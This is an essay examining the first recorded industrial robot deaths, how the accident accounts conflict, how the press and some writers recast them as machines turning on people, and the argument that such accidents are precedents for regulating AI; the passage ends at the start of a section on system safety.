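# Early Industrial Robot Deaths as Analogies for Catastrophic AI Risk

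## The first people killed by industrial robots

Industrial robots killed a few factory workers in the United States and Japan between 1979 and 1984, when manufacturers had begun to install the machines in large numbers. Three of these deaths are fairly well documented. Robert Williams died at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981, and a die-cast operator, whom investigators did not name, at a Michigan company in 1984. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) still cite such deaths. Some treat them as precedents that show what rules a new technology needs, and some as early signs of a catastrophe, meaning harm to very many people at once or in a linked series. Critics reply that the comparison is misleading, though they disagree about which way it misleads. Much of that dispute depends on details of the accidents, and the surviving accounts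 disagree on some of them.

### How early robots worked

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves parts or tools in a factory by following stored steps. American industry first used one in 1961, but the numbers rose steeply only from the late 1970s. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a notice in the weekly bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), estimated that American workplaces had 6,200 robots in 1982, or 22 percent of the world total, which implies about 28,000 worldwide. Yet *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the safety institute of Japan's labour ministry, counted more than 90,000 in Japan alone. The figures probably conflict because people used the word "robot" differently. The Japanese industrial standard sorted robots into six types, starting with hand-operated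 arms and machines with a fixed sequence that was hard to change. Some American engineers wanted to reserve the name for servo-controlled machines, whose drives correct their own position, and anything more advanced.

Workers taught many robot models by steering the arm to each position with a hand-held control box called a teach pendant. A memory device stored the positions, their order and the speed, and the robot then repeated the sequence. Because the arm had to move during teaching, the worker stood close to it with the power on. Other models took their steps from punched tape or from pins on a board. Once a robot ran automatically, its controller usually could not detect a person in the way. The sensors on an advanced model monitored the robot's own control and drive systems.

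A robot's work envelope is the space that any part of it can reach while it moves. Kawaguchi and colleagues considered this one of the main differences between robots and older factory machinery. Most machines are dangerous at some point inside the machine. A crane swings its load over places where people work, but a driver controls it. A robot's arm moves through open floor space with nobody at the controls, and the danger extends further if the gripper lets go of a part.

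A motionless robot could also be fully powered. Kawaguchi and colleagues listed seven kinds of stop, from the emergency button to the end of the program, and warned especially about robots that stood still while waiting for a condition, such as the arrival of a part. The arm moved as soon as a limit switch or a signal from a neighbouring machine supplied the condition. Manufacturers disagreed on whether an emergency stop should cut the main power. Breakdowns also gave people frequent reasons to enter the robot's work area. In a 1981 trade-magazine survey, three quarters of respondents put the average time between breakdowns at under 1,000 hours, and 28.7 percent put it at under 100.

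Two protections recur in the accident reports. An interlock is a switch that cuts a machine's power when someone opens a gate or guard, but an interlock on a gate doesn't protect a person who gets in some other way. Lockout-tagout is the procedure of shutting off and locking a machine's power before anyone works inside it, with a tag to warn others, and it only works if workers follow it. Kawaguchi and colleagues thought that workers on larger production lines were more tempted to deal with problems while the power was on, because stopping a long line costs more.

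### Robert Williams, 1979

Williams was 25 and one of three operators of a five-storey automated parts store at Ford's Michigan Casting Center in Flat Rock. One-ton transfer vehicles, which were carts with rubber wheels and mechanical arms, moved castings to and from the shelves. Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton, had designed and made the system for Ford.

According to Judge Sullivan's 1987 opinion for the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Williams went into the third level of the store to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Other accounts differ on what the malfunction was. In one version, repeated in IBTimes UK's 2026 article *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him*, the system was giving wrong inventory readings and Williams climbed up to check the stock by hand. According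 to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was too slow at retrieving parts, and its arm hit Williams on the head while he was fetching one himself. The two faults are compatible, since a store with a wrong inventory will also be slow to deliver. Williams's body lay in the rack for about half an hour before co-workers noticed he was missing and went to look.

The date of death is uncertain by a day. The museum, IBTimes UK and most popular accounts give 25 January 1979, while Sullivan gave 26 January. A court opinion would normally be more reliable than a retelling, but nothing in the appeal depended on the date, so the judges had no reason to check it. A death certificate would settle the question.

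Williams's widow, Sandra, sued on behalf of his estate. The heading of *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1987) lists four defendants: Litton's Unit Handling Systems division, Diamond Steel Construction Company, Giffels Associates and Ann Arbor Terminal. Ford was not among them because Michigan's workers' compensation law shields employers from ordinary damages claims over workplace injuries. The estate argued that Litton had been negligent in designing, making and supplying the storage system and had failed to warn Williams of foreseeable dangers inside it. The family said that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people that it was near. In August 1983, after deliberating for two and a half hours, the jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty and awarded $10 million. Newspapers reported in January 1984 that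 the sum had risen to $15 million, a figure that appears in neither of the later appeal opinions.

The family probably never received either amount. Litton settled for less than the verdict, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in the same case, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Justice Levin, 1989). Both sides stipulated in the settlement that Litton did not admit negligence or breach of warranty, or concede that the verdict was proper.

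Litton then sought indemnity from Ford, which would have required Ford to reimburse what Litton had paid. It said Ford had broken two promises. Ford had agreed to send its employees to Litton's training programmes, and Williams had not gone. Ford had also agreed to keep people out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, and had let Williams in while it was off. A trial judge allowed the claim to go forward, but the Court of Appeals reversed that decision in December 1987, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal two years later.

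The judges based their reasoning on the law of indemnity and did not rule on the facts of the accident. Without an express contract, only a party free of active fault can claim indemnity, and the estate had accused Litton only of active fault. Sullivan wrote that if Litton believed Ford alone had caused the death, that was a complete defence against the estate, to be proved at the original trial, where the evidence had not supported it. Levin added that an employer's promise to train people is not a promise to pay damages if it fails to, especially when the legislature has removed that liability. So no court decided whether the lockout was off or whether Williams had missed his training. Both claims come from Litton, which was trying to shift a large liability to Ford. Before the settlement, a jury had found that the maker of the system was negligent.

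### Kenji Urada, 1981

Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, died on 4 July 1981. Kawasaki had built the robot under licence from the American company Unimation. The authorities made the circumstances public only in December, after the labour standards bureau of Hyogo prefecture finished its investigation.

Urada had gone to deal with a malfunction. The barrier around the robot had an interlock that would have cut the power if he had opened it, but he climbed over. He then apparently started the robot by accident. The arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and co-workers could not stop it because they did not know the controls. The bureau concluded that workers at the plant were not familiar enough with the robots and that the machines were not sufficiently regulated. Kawasaki removed the robot from the plant and put man-high fences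 around the two that remained.

藤森 (Fujimori) writes in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a paper on Japan's special rules for industrial robots, that Urada was inspecting and servicing the equipment around the robot when the arm pressed into his back, and that he died of ruptured internal organs. Robot safety specialists in Japan know the accident as "the Urada case". Fujimori describes it as a common type of accident, in which a worker steps into the robot's range to deal with a problem and the robot abruptly resumes operation. On that reading, the movement that killed Urada was part of the robot's normal working cycle. A labour ministry survey found six injuries or deaths from industrial robots in Japan in 1981, five of them from contact with the arm.

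Sources disagree about how the robot came to move. The usual story is that Urada touched the "on" switch by mistake. Zyga (2009), in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws*, writes that Urada, in his haste, failed to turn the robot off completely. A third possibility comes from the technical note by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which describes an accident without giving a name, place or date. A worker noticed trouble in a shaving machine that a robot served. He switched off the link between the machine and the robot, adjusted the machine by hand, and switched the link back on. The robot, which had been waiting behind him, extended its arm fully and pressed him against the machine.

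That closely resembles Urada's death, though nobody has confirmed the match. If it was his accident, he did cut the connection before working, and he died carrying out the last routine step of the repair within the arm's reach. A slip of the hand would be the worker's fault, but whoever laid out the workstation would be responsible for a link switch that a man can throw while standing in front of a live arm.

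### The Michigan die-cast operator, 1984

The third death is by far the best documented. A month later, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal agency for workplace safety research, sent an epidemiologist and two engineers to the factory. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes what they learned from the site and from interviews with managers, workers, the union and the rescuers.

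The company had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of which it had automated with robots in the previous two years. It ran around the clock in three shifts, lately six or seven days a week. The robot was a Unimate, a hydraulic arm made by Unimation. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) note in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, the NIOSH team's journal article on the case, that the company had bought it second-hand. The robot's 27-step program took about a minute. The arm pulled a hot casting from the die-casting machine, dipped it into a quench tank and set it into a press that trimmed off excess metal.

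A safety rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the work envelope but left two openings. NIOSH measured one at 32 inches wide, between the gate and the die-casting machine, and the other at 19 inches, at the far end beside the trim press. A steel "safety pole" four inches thick stood inside the rail to block the arm if it swung out of control.

The operator was 34 and had 15 years' experience in die-casting. His colleagues thought him very good with the robot, which he had nicknamed "Robby". He had finished the manufacturer's one-week course only three weeks earlier, according to *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, an alert NIOSH issued in December 1984. The course had covered the rule against entering the robot's envelope while it was running. Fellow workers had seen him break the rule before and warned him.

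At about one o'clock on Saturday 21 July 1984, the operator went in over the rail or through one of the gaps. Nobody knows why, but he had an air gun with him, and several colleagues guessed that he wanted to blow scrap metal off the floor, a job someone else usually did while the robot was on hold. A man at the next station, who could not see him, heard the air hose hissing for ten to fifteen minutes before walking over. He found the operator upright but slumped, with the rear of the robot against his chest and the safety pole behind him. The robot had stalled on his body and was still pressing, because it had not completed its programmed path and had no routine for reversing when it met an obstruction. Co-workers could not release him with the teach pendant, but the director of manufacturing freed him with a second pendant from the other robot. The operator died in hospital five days later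 of brain damage from the cardiac arrest that the steady pressure had caused. X-rays showed no broken bones, and the medical examiner found no sign of crushing.

Based on the NIOSH investigation, CDC named three factors that may have contributed to the death. Judging by his conduct, the operator was very confident, perhaps too confident, that he could work safely around the moving robot. The rail was probably better at stopping people from straying in than at stopping someone who meant to enter. People watch the gripper end of a robot arm, and neither he nor anyone else seems to have recognised the pinch point between the pole and the back of the robot, where he died.

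NIOSH's investigators wrote in their summary that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", and they repeated that judgment in the journal article. But their own measurements suggest that inadequate safeguards also contributed. A person could walk through a 32-inch gap without climbing anything or opening the gate, so the interlock would never have operated. The pole that killed him was a safety device that the company had added to a used machine in an existing production line. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged this and advised against using such poles. The company later replaced the rail with a wire fence that closed both gaps.

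### Which death was first

Sources have described each of the three deaths as a first. The Computer History Museum calls Williams the first human killed by a robot. Zyga calls Urada the first recorded victim. In 1985 CDC, relying on NIOSH, described the die-cast operator's death as the first documented robot fatality in the United States, and a year later Sanderson and colleagues called it the "first publicly documented" one. By then a Michigan jury had already returned a verdict in open court over Williams's death, and the sum it awarded had made national news.

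NIOSH did not explain the omission, but two explanations are plausible. First, no one may have been counting robot deaths systematically. NIOSH heard of the 1984 death only because a medical examiner reported it to a consumer safety agency under a voluntary scheme, and a surveillance programme for robot accidents was still being set up when the journal article appeared. Second, the machine may not have counted as a robot. Sanderson and colleagues used the Robot Institute of America's definition, under which a robot is a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator" that moves through variable programmed motions. An arm that unloads castings fits this definition, but a cart that shuttles between warehouse shelves fits it less well, even with an arm attached. Kawaguchi and colleagues similarly limited their 1982 study to powerful, self-acting arms and left driverless carriers for later work.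 The Michigan judges, who did not need to define a robot, wrote of a "robotic" storage area and a "robotic machine".

If Williams's transfer vehicle does not count, the title does not pass safely to Urada. CDC knew of two deaths in Japan, and a year later Sanderson and colleagues had descriptions of four, all without dates:

- a repairman climbed a safety fence and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine;
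- a worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part;
- a man stepped between a robot and a planer and restarted the robot before he was clear;
- a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was inside its envelope.

The last three closely match the three unnamed accidents in the note by Kawaguchi and colleagues. Details of Urada's death appear in both the first and third descriptions, so one accident may have been listed twice. Any of the other accidents could have happened before his.

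Some deaths may also be missing from every list. Japanese accident reports had no category for robots at the time, as Kawaguchi and colleagues complained, so robot cases could not be told apart from those involving ordinary powered machinery. *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, by Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues, cites the same difficulty elsewhere and an estimate that a high percentage of robot accidents may have gone unrecorded. The evidence shows at most that Williams's death is the earliest known one in which judges described the machine as robotic.

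### What the deaths have in common

All three workers entered a space where a powered machine was moving or about to move. Williams went in to investigate a fault, Urada to repair one, and the die-cast operator apparently to clear up scrap. Williams and Urada were hit from behind, and the operator died against the part of the robot that nobody was watching. The safeguards did not protect them, for different reasons. Urada climbed past an interlock that would have worked. The operator's interlock was on a gate that had a gap beside it. Williams's estate said the machine had no protection, while Litton said Ford had left the protection switched off.

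Sanderson and colleagues listed similar features shared by the die-cast death and the four in Japan. The victims were experienced and trained, went in to fix what they saw as a problem, and knowingly or unknowingly broke or bypassed safety measures. The robot struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. The investigators acknowledged that five cases were few. They left out Williams, who fits the list well in that he went in to fix a perceived problem and was struck from behind. The other three features are less certain in his case. Litton complained that he had no training, and neither court recorded a claim that he had defeated a safeguard himself. Including him makes the list read less like a description of overconfident workers.

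Even so, opinion at the time leaned towards blaming the worker. In 1985 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, cited the 1981 death in Japan and attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. But in Japanese investigations summarised in the agency's own safety encyclopaedia (ILO, 2011), faults in the electronic control circuits accounted for more than half of robot accidents and human error for less than a fifth. These figures cover accidents in general and do not apply directly to the deaths. Urada's robot seems to have been resuming its normal cycle, and the die-cast robot was still running its program. Levin's passing reference to a "malfunctioning" machine is the only suggestion that the vehicle that hit Williams might have moved when it should not have, and he did not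 say what was wrong with it.

Three decades after Urada's death, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) reviewed Japanese robot accidents in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis and Questionnaire* and found that the most common cause was still a person entering the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

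## How single deaths were reported as the start of a robot threat

The investigators who examined these deaths wrote about fences, switches and gaps in a rail. Most people who have heard of Williams or Urada read about them in newspapers or on websites, where writers often presented a single accident as the beginning of a larger danger. Framing is the choice of what to present an event as an example of. In these stories it usually involves some or all of four steps:

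- calling the death a first;
- making the robot the subject of the verb, as in "robot kills man";
- leaving out the employer and the missing guard;
- placing the death in a series that ends with intelligent machines.

Some of these steps mislead more than others. Calling a death the first can be accurate, and "robot kills man" is ordinary English. Leaving the guard out of the report is more serious, because it hides a cause that somebody could have fixed. Presenting the death as the start of a series is a prediction, which needs evidence from outside the accident.

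### The first reports

On 8 December 1981, after the Japanese authorities released the circumstances of Urada's death, the news agency United Press International (UPI) described him as the first person killed by a robot. The Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, ran the UPI story under the headline "Killer robot: Japanese worker first victim of technological revolution". The headline in UPI's own archive is the plainer "Robot kills man", and the Guardian's headline the next day was "Robot kills factory worker".

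The text of the UPI story mentioned the barrier, the apparently accidental start and the co-workers' unfamiliarity with the controls, so anyone who read to the end would have recognised an industrial accident. But the Utah headline called Urada the first victim of a revolution, which suggests that others will follow. It blamed a broad historical change for his death and did not mention his employer, Kawasaki.

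Details changed as people retold the story. By early 1982, one American version had a robot stabbing a worker to death in Tokyo. That June, *Beware of robots!* (1982), a short item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man. It credited the claim to London's Daily Telegraph but did not name the man or the plant, or give a date. If it referred to Urada's death, nothing in the labour bureau's findings supports the word "berserk".

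The item reported that Britain's Machine Tool Trades Association and Health and Safety Executive had written a safety guide for factories that used robots. The newspaper introduced the guide as a way "to keep robots subservient". Some of the imagery came from the trade association itself, which compared welding robots to "dangerous birds" with probes for beaks and warned that robots moved in "unpredictable patterns".

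That warning had some basis. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* quoted a Japanese labour ministry official as saying in 1987 that accidents with industrial robots had killed ten people in nine years. Six of them died when a robot made an unexpected movement, such as turning left instead of right. Some of those robots may have malfunctioned, and others may have followed their programs while the worker expected something else. The official's figures do not separate the two. In both cases the fault was in the machine or in someone's knowledge of it, whereas "berserk" implies rage.

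Some reports at the time were more sober. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times carried a Reuters story in which the ILO asked designers to build protection into every robot and to make robots give a signal if they started to move near workers. The story cited the 1981 death as a reason for better design and more careful work, and did not suggest that robots were becoming a threat.

### Baunatal and later accidents

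At the end of June 2015, a 22-year-old contractor died at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany. He was part of a team installing a stationary robot when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. A company spokesman, Heiko Hillwig, said the robot normally worked inside a confined area and that initial conclusions pointed to human error rather than a problem with the robot.

File 770's *Asimov's Laws Violated*, a post on a science-fiction fan site, quoted the opening of the Guardian's report, "A robot has killed a contractor". The post pointed out that people say "has killed" about both murderers and falling walls, so the phrase invites readers to imagine that the robot acted on purpose without claiming that it did. The US Department of Labor's log of such accidents uses different wording, with titles like "Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Robot", as the law professor Ryan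 Calo mentioned in an interview with Popular Science, *You Shouldn't Be Afraid Of That Killer Volkswagen Robot*. Even that interview, which the magazine published to calm its readers, used the word "killer" in its headline.

The website Liberty Voice went much further, with the headline "German Robot Kills Volkswagen Worker as Real Rise of Machines Reported". Its writer called the death evidence of "machines and robots rising against the human race" and asked whether people would always be able to control robots far superior to themselves. The article was based on one accident during the installation of a machine that handles car parts. File 770 reprinted the passage with a sceptical introduction, and joked that this was how responsible internet journalism worked.

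Nearly all of this coverage mentioned Volkswagen, but mainly as the source of the explanation. "Human error" was the company's early finding about an accident in its own plant, and it left readers who rejected the idea of a malicious robot to conclude that the contractor had been careless. For a fuller account, reporters could have asked why the robot could move under power while a man stood within its reach, and who had planned the installation.

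Later that summer Ramji Lal, aged 24, died at a car-parts factory in Manesar, India. A co-worker said that Lal had reached from behind a welding robot to adjust a metal sheet that had slipped, and that the robot's welding sticks had pierced his abdomen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, gathered headlines about the death in *Worker killed by robot in welding accident at car parts factory*. Several again made the robot the subject, including "Robot kills co-worker in a car factory in India", which presented Lal as the robot's colleague. *Robot kills a man at Haryana's Manesar factory* (2015), from the motoring website ZigWheels, reported an electric shock instead of a stab wound and compared the accident to the start of a science-fiction film about a robot apocalypse.

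Another report in the AI Incident Database did mention that the co-worker had called the robot "pre-programmed" and that workers' associations were blaming the factory for a lack of safety features. The article then turned to a recent call by more than 1,000 scientists and robotics experts, including Stephen Hawking, for a ban on autonomous weapons. The death and the proposed ban had little in common beyond involving robots and being in the news.

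A database can create the same connection by including an accident. In 2021 a robot injured an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas, and the press took up the story in December 2023. Ivanova (2023) wrote in the headline of *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, published in Fortune, that this "could become a new reality". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then used the same verb in *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the reasons for listing the case included a guess that the robot was "likely AI-enabled or automated". Nearly every factory robot is automated, so Urada's robot would qualify too. The summary also mentioned that someone had mistakenly left the robot active during maintenance, the kind of mistake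 lockout-tagout is meant to prevent.

Articles sometimes included statements that contradicted their own headlines. When a machine in South Korea killed a worker in 2023, Blaze News announced that a robot had slaughtered him after "allegedly mistaking him for a box of paprika". The same article quoted the lead investigator, who said the machine was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A police official added that this was clearly not a case of a robot confusing a human with a box.

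### Anniversary articles on Williams

Because Williams is known as the first person killed by a robot, editors can commemorate the date of his death. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists it as a record, with fields for who, what, where and when. His title is less certain than that entry suggests. In *How to Keep Employees Safe from Robots*, the lawyer Butera (2015) still identified the 1984 Michigan die-cast accident as the first such death in the United States. The unnamed operator killed in that accident rarely appears in popular accounts.

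Anniversary articles linked the death to future concerns about robots well before the current interest in AI. Wired marked the date in 2010, and a summary of its piece survives in Georgia Tech's *Jan. 25, 1979* (2011). The summary puts the plant in the wrong Michigan town, Flint, and notes that the authorities ruled the death an industrial accident. The accident served only to introduce a modest claim from Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, that ethical questions about humans and robots were likely to become more urgent.

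Later writers linked early robot deaths more closely to AI. In *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*, Hale (2024) reported the Ford accident, the lawsuit and the complaint about missing safety devices. He noted that most scholars hold people responsible for the machines they build, and ended by asking how responsibility might shift as AI becomes "potentially uncontrollable".

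For the anniversary in January 2026, Tom's Hardware had "first human to be killed by a robot" in its headline. IBTimes UK called the accident the first recorded instance of a machine taking a person's life. Taken literally, that is false, since machinery had been killing factory workers for well over a century. The IBTimes UK article described the lawsuit and the award but did not name Litton, the manufacturer, or explain what the jury found it had done wrong. It ended by discussing combat drones that find and destroy targets, under the heading "A Legacy of Risk in the Age of AI". Litton's vehicle was designed to fetch castings and has little in common with drones designed to kill beyond the word "robot".

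Both Hale and IBTimes UK quoted Paul Rosen, the lawyer for Williams's family, who warned against going back to the Industrial Revolution's notion that "people are expendable". He was comparing Litton to the mill owners of the past, so he presented the death as another example of the danger in how companies treat workers, rather than as the start of a robot threat. The anniversary articles included his words but then moved on to intelligent machines, which makes his point about companies easy to miss.

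Some popular accounts differ from this pattern. WGRD, a Michigan radio station, opened with killer robots from films but then told readers that real robots were nowhere near that level of sentience. It attributed the death to a lack of separation between the man and the machine. HowStuffWorks mentioned that no alarm had warned Williams and that a jury had faulted the design, but it also wrote of "the artificial intelligence involved" in 1979, implying that the parts store had contained an early, inadequate form of AI.

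### Hallevy's account of Urada's death

The most elaborate distortion is an account of Urada's death by Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law, in his 2013 book *When Robots Kill*. In the passage that Hale quotes, Hallevy writes that the robot erroneously identified Urada as "a threat to its mission" and calculated that the most efficient way to remove him was to push him into an adjacent machine. In this account, the robot then smashed him into that machine with its hydraulic arm, killed him instantly and "resumed its duties".

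The reports match the recorded findings only on the physical outcome, in which the arm pressed Urada against a neighbouring machine. The labour standards bureau pointed to poorly regulated machines and workers unfamiliar with them. Accounts differ on how the robot started, but in all of them it then followed its stored steps.

To do what Hallevy describes, the robot would have needed to detect Urada, represent its task in a way that allowed for threats, and compare possible responses. Robots of that generation usually could do none of this and only repeated stored movements. The arm pushed Urada into the neighbouring machine because he was standing between the two. If Fujimori is right that the robot was resuming its normal operation, the fatal push was part of that operation, and the robot did not interrupt its work to kill him. The two sentences that Hale quotes do not mention a barrier,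 an interlock or co-workers struggling with unfamiliar controls.

The invented details happen to be the ones needed to fit Hallevy's legal theory. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) had proposed three ways to apply criminal law to AI. The first treats the machine as the instrument of a person who commits a crime through it. The second holds programmers or users liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. The third holds the machine itself liable, which requires a criminal act and some form of awareness. Hallevy told the Washington Post in 2013, in a passage quoted by The Hustle, that the law defines awareness narrowly, as absorbing sensory data and processing it into an internal image. A robot that identifies a threat would meet that definition, but the robot that killed Urada would not, because it had no sensory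 data about him.

Hallevy wrote in the abstract of *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, his article on AI robots and criminal offences, that robots used as mere tools did not really differ from screwdrivers, cars or telephones. An arm that replays taught positions is such a tool, so Hallevy's own distinction rules the case out.

It is unclear where the threat story came from. Zyga's 2009 article, *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws*, already used the phrases "powerful hydraulic arm" and "adjacent machinery", and the similar wording suggests that Hallevy drew on that article or one of its sources. But Zyga does not describe the robot as making any judgment.

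Writers whose main subject was something else then repeated the story. VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017) called the machine an "AI robot" and reported that "for some reason" it had identified Urada as a threat. The article discussed Hallevy's book further down but presented this claim as fact. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) wrote in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an Atlantic essay arguing for regulation, that the robot "simply determined" the most efficient way to eliminate the threat. They credited Hallevy but left out his statement that the robot had made an error, so the mistaken judgment he described now read as a cold decision.

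The quotation also weakens their essay. They wrote that the early industrial robots had malfunctioned, and worried that AI-controlled robots were now moving from accidental killing to "deciding" to kill. If a robot had already worked out how to eliminate a man in 1981, deciding to kill would not be new.

Hale told readers that Urada reportedly switched the robot on by accident, then introduced Hallevy's version with the word "sensationally". Yet he made a similar claim about Williams, writing that the Ford system had misidentified him as an inanimate object to be moved out of storage. Neither appeal opinion contains such a finding. In each case, as in the paprika headline from South Korea, the writer says a machine misidentified a person when it could not recognise people at all. That makes the accident easier to picture, but it also makes better recognition look like the remedy when a fence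 or a locked switch might have been enough.

### Why such stories travel

Industrial robots kill few people. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite 41 recorded deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, when work injuries killed more than 4,500 people every year. The number of robot deaths therefore does little to explain the attention they receive.

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a general explanation in *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, how well science understood them and how much control people had over them. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. One was dread, which combined lack of control with the potential for catastrophe, and the other was how unknown the risk seemed, with new and unobservable hazards rated highest. Death counts explained much less of the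 public's concern than experts expected.

Slovic used the term "signal value", or signal potential, for how strongly people take an accident as a sign that more and worse accidents will follow. People gave higher signal ratings to hazards that they dreaded and did not understand. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or in a genetics laboratory may alarm a whole country, while a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because trains are familiar. Slovic's main example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which happened two months after Williams died. It killed nobody at the time, but it brought stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power around the world.

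*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, adds an account of how the alarm spreads. It treats news of an accident as a signal that passes through "stations", including journalists, scientists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends. People at each station select parts of the message, strengthen or weaken them, and attach their own meanings. The public's response can then cause secondary effects, such as lawsuits, lost sales or new laws, which produce more news. Kasperson and colleagues thought the amount of coverage, disputes, dramatic wording and symbolic associations all influenced the result.

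The robot stories fit this account well. "Berserk" is dramatic, and "robot" has associations that "transfer vehicle" lacks because it comes from a 1920 play in which artificial workers wipe out humanity. Critics can also act as stations, as File 770 did when it reprinted Liberty Voice's article to mock it. The process also weakens parts of the message. The complaint about missing safety features at Manesar and the Hyogo bureau's findings on Urada's death spread much less widely than the stories about robots.

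Signal value can also help explain why the stories lasted. By 2015 factory robots had been common for three decades, so on Slovic's theory accidents with them should have become less alarming. But writers had begun to connect the deaths with AI, which was unfamiliar, as robots had been in 1981. This explanation is plausible but made after the fact. Headlines show what editors expected readers to care about but don't measure how alarmed anyone became. Kasperson and colleagues' conceptual framework can also describe almost any public reaction as amplification or its opposite, without predicting which will occur.

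Neither theory settles whether alarm is warranted. Slovic did not regard the public's reactions as simply mistaken, and people have good reason to revise their estimate of risk more after an accident with a new technology. Suppose a familiar machine has caused 100 deaths in a million machine-years and a new one has caused one death in 10,000. The observed rates are the same, but one more death would raise the estimate for the familiar machine by 1 percent and double the estimate for the new one. People who react more strongly to a death caused by the new machine are responding to how little anyone knows about its risk.

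That reasoning applies to further accidents of the same kind. Urada's death was strong evidence in 1981 that workers who entered a robot's work envelope were in danger. Whether it was also evidence about intelligent machines depends on what they have in common with his robot. The surveys behind signal value could not answer that, because they recorded what people thought an accident foretold but did not compare those expectations with later accidents.

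## The view that machine accidents are precedents for regulating AI

Writers who treat robot deaths as precedents for AI mainly use them to show what should be done, rather than to predict what will happen. They argue that engineers and governments already know a good deal about making dangerous machines safer, and that companies that build AI should have to use that knowledge. The argument can hold even though a 1979 parts store works differently from a chatbot, as long as the organisations behind them can go wrong in similar ways.

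### Schneier and Ottenheimer's argument

Schneier and Ottenheimer, who work in computer security, set out a popular version of this view in their Atlantic essay. They begin by saying that machines have been killing people for decades. They cite the deaths of Williams and Urada, though they repeat Hallevy's mistaken account of Urada's. They also mention a robotic anti-aircraft cannon that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, possibly because of a software failure, and a medical robot implicated in the death of a patient, Stephen Pettitt. They then argue that AI gives machines more ways to do harm, citing self-driving cars on public roads, robotic "dogs" used by police forces, and software that developers are connecting to tools that act on the physical world. They write that official estimates link Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, to more than 40 deaths since January 2016.

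Schneier and Ottenheimer next accuse companies of resisting safety rules. Their main example is a report in Time that OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials not to classify models like ChatGPT as "high risk", a label that brings strict legal duties. OpenAI reportedly argued that it did not intend its products for high-risk uses. Schneier and Ottenheimer compare this to the owners of the Titanic asking to skip the lifeboat inspection because the ship was a "general purpose" vessel that could also sail in warm seas. They cite aviation and workplace safety as evidence that people can prevent accidents if they discuss them openly and let experts examine them. They conclude that governments should regulate AI as they came to regulate boilers and aircraft, with laws that settle who is responsible when a robot causes harm and require companies to model threats in advance.

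Schneier and Ottenheimer also use the deaths to argue that existing machines deserve more concern than superintelligence. They ask why anyone should fear a theoretical superintelligent program when "more immediate problems are at our doorstep". The recorded deaths show that existing machines kill people, but they aren't evidence about whether a superintelligent program is possible or how dangerous it would be. A reader could therefore accept the rest of the essay and still worry about both existing machines and superintelligence.

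The accusation against companies applies less well to the robot industry than to OpenAI. Litton tried to pass its liability for Williams's death to Ford, but Schneier and Ottenheimer themselves say that an industry body, the Robotic Industries Association, was instrumental in developing robot safety standards.

The early deaths are most relevant to the claim about open examination. Other factories could learn what to change from NIOSH's published account of the 1984 accident. They could learn from the lawsuit over Williams's death that a negligent design might be expensive, but much less about which change would have saved him.

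Schneier and Ottenheimer write that today's AI-related robot deaths "are no different from the robot accidents of the past". But their examples include a storage cart, a cannon, a surgical machine and a car, which have little technology in common. If these accidents are alike, the similarity must be in the people and companies that designed, sold and supervised the machines. Safety researchers have developed this idea in much more detail.

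### System safety and its application to AI

System safety is the engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in the whole system of machines, people and management. Aerospace engineers began it in the 1950s, and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended it to software-controlled systems. She also made a version of the boiler argument long before the current interest in AI. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1994) drew parallels between problems in 19th-century steam engines and software engineering, and urged engineers to learn from the earlier mistakes.

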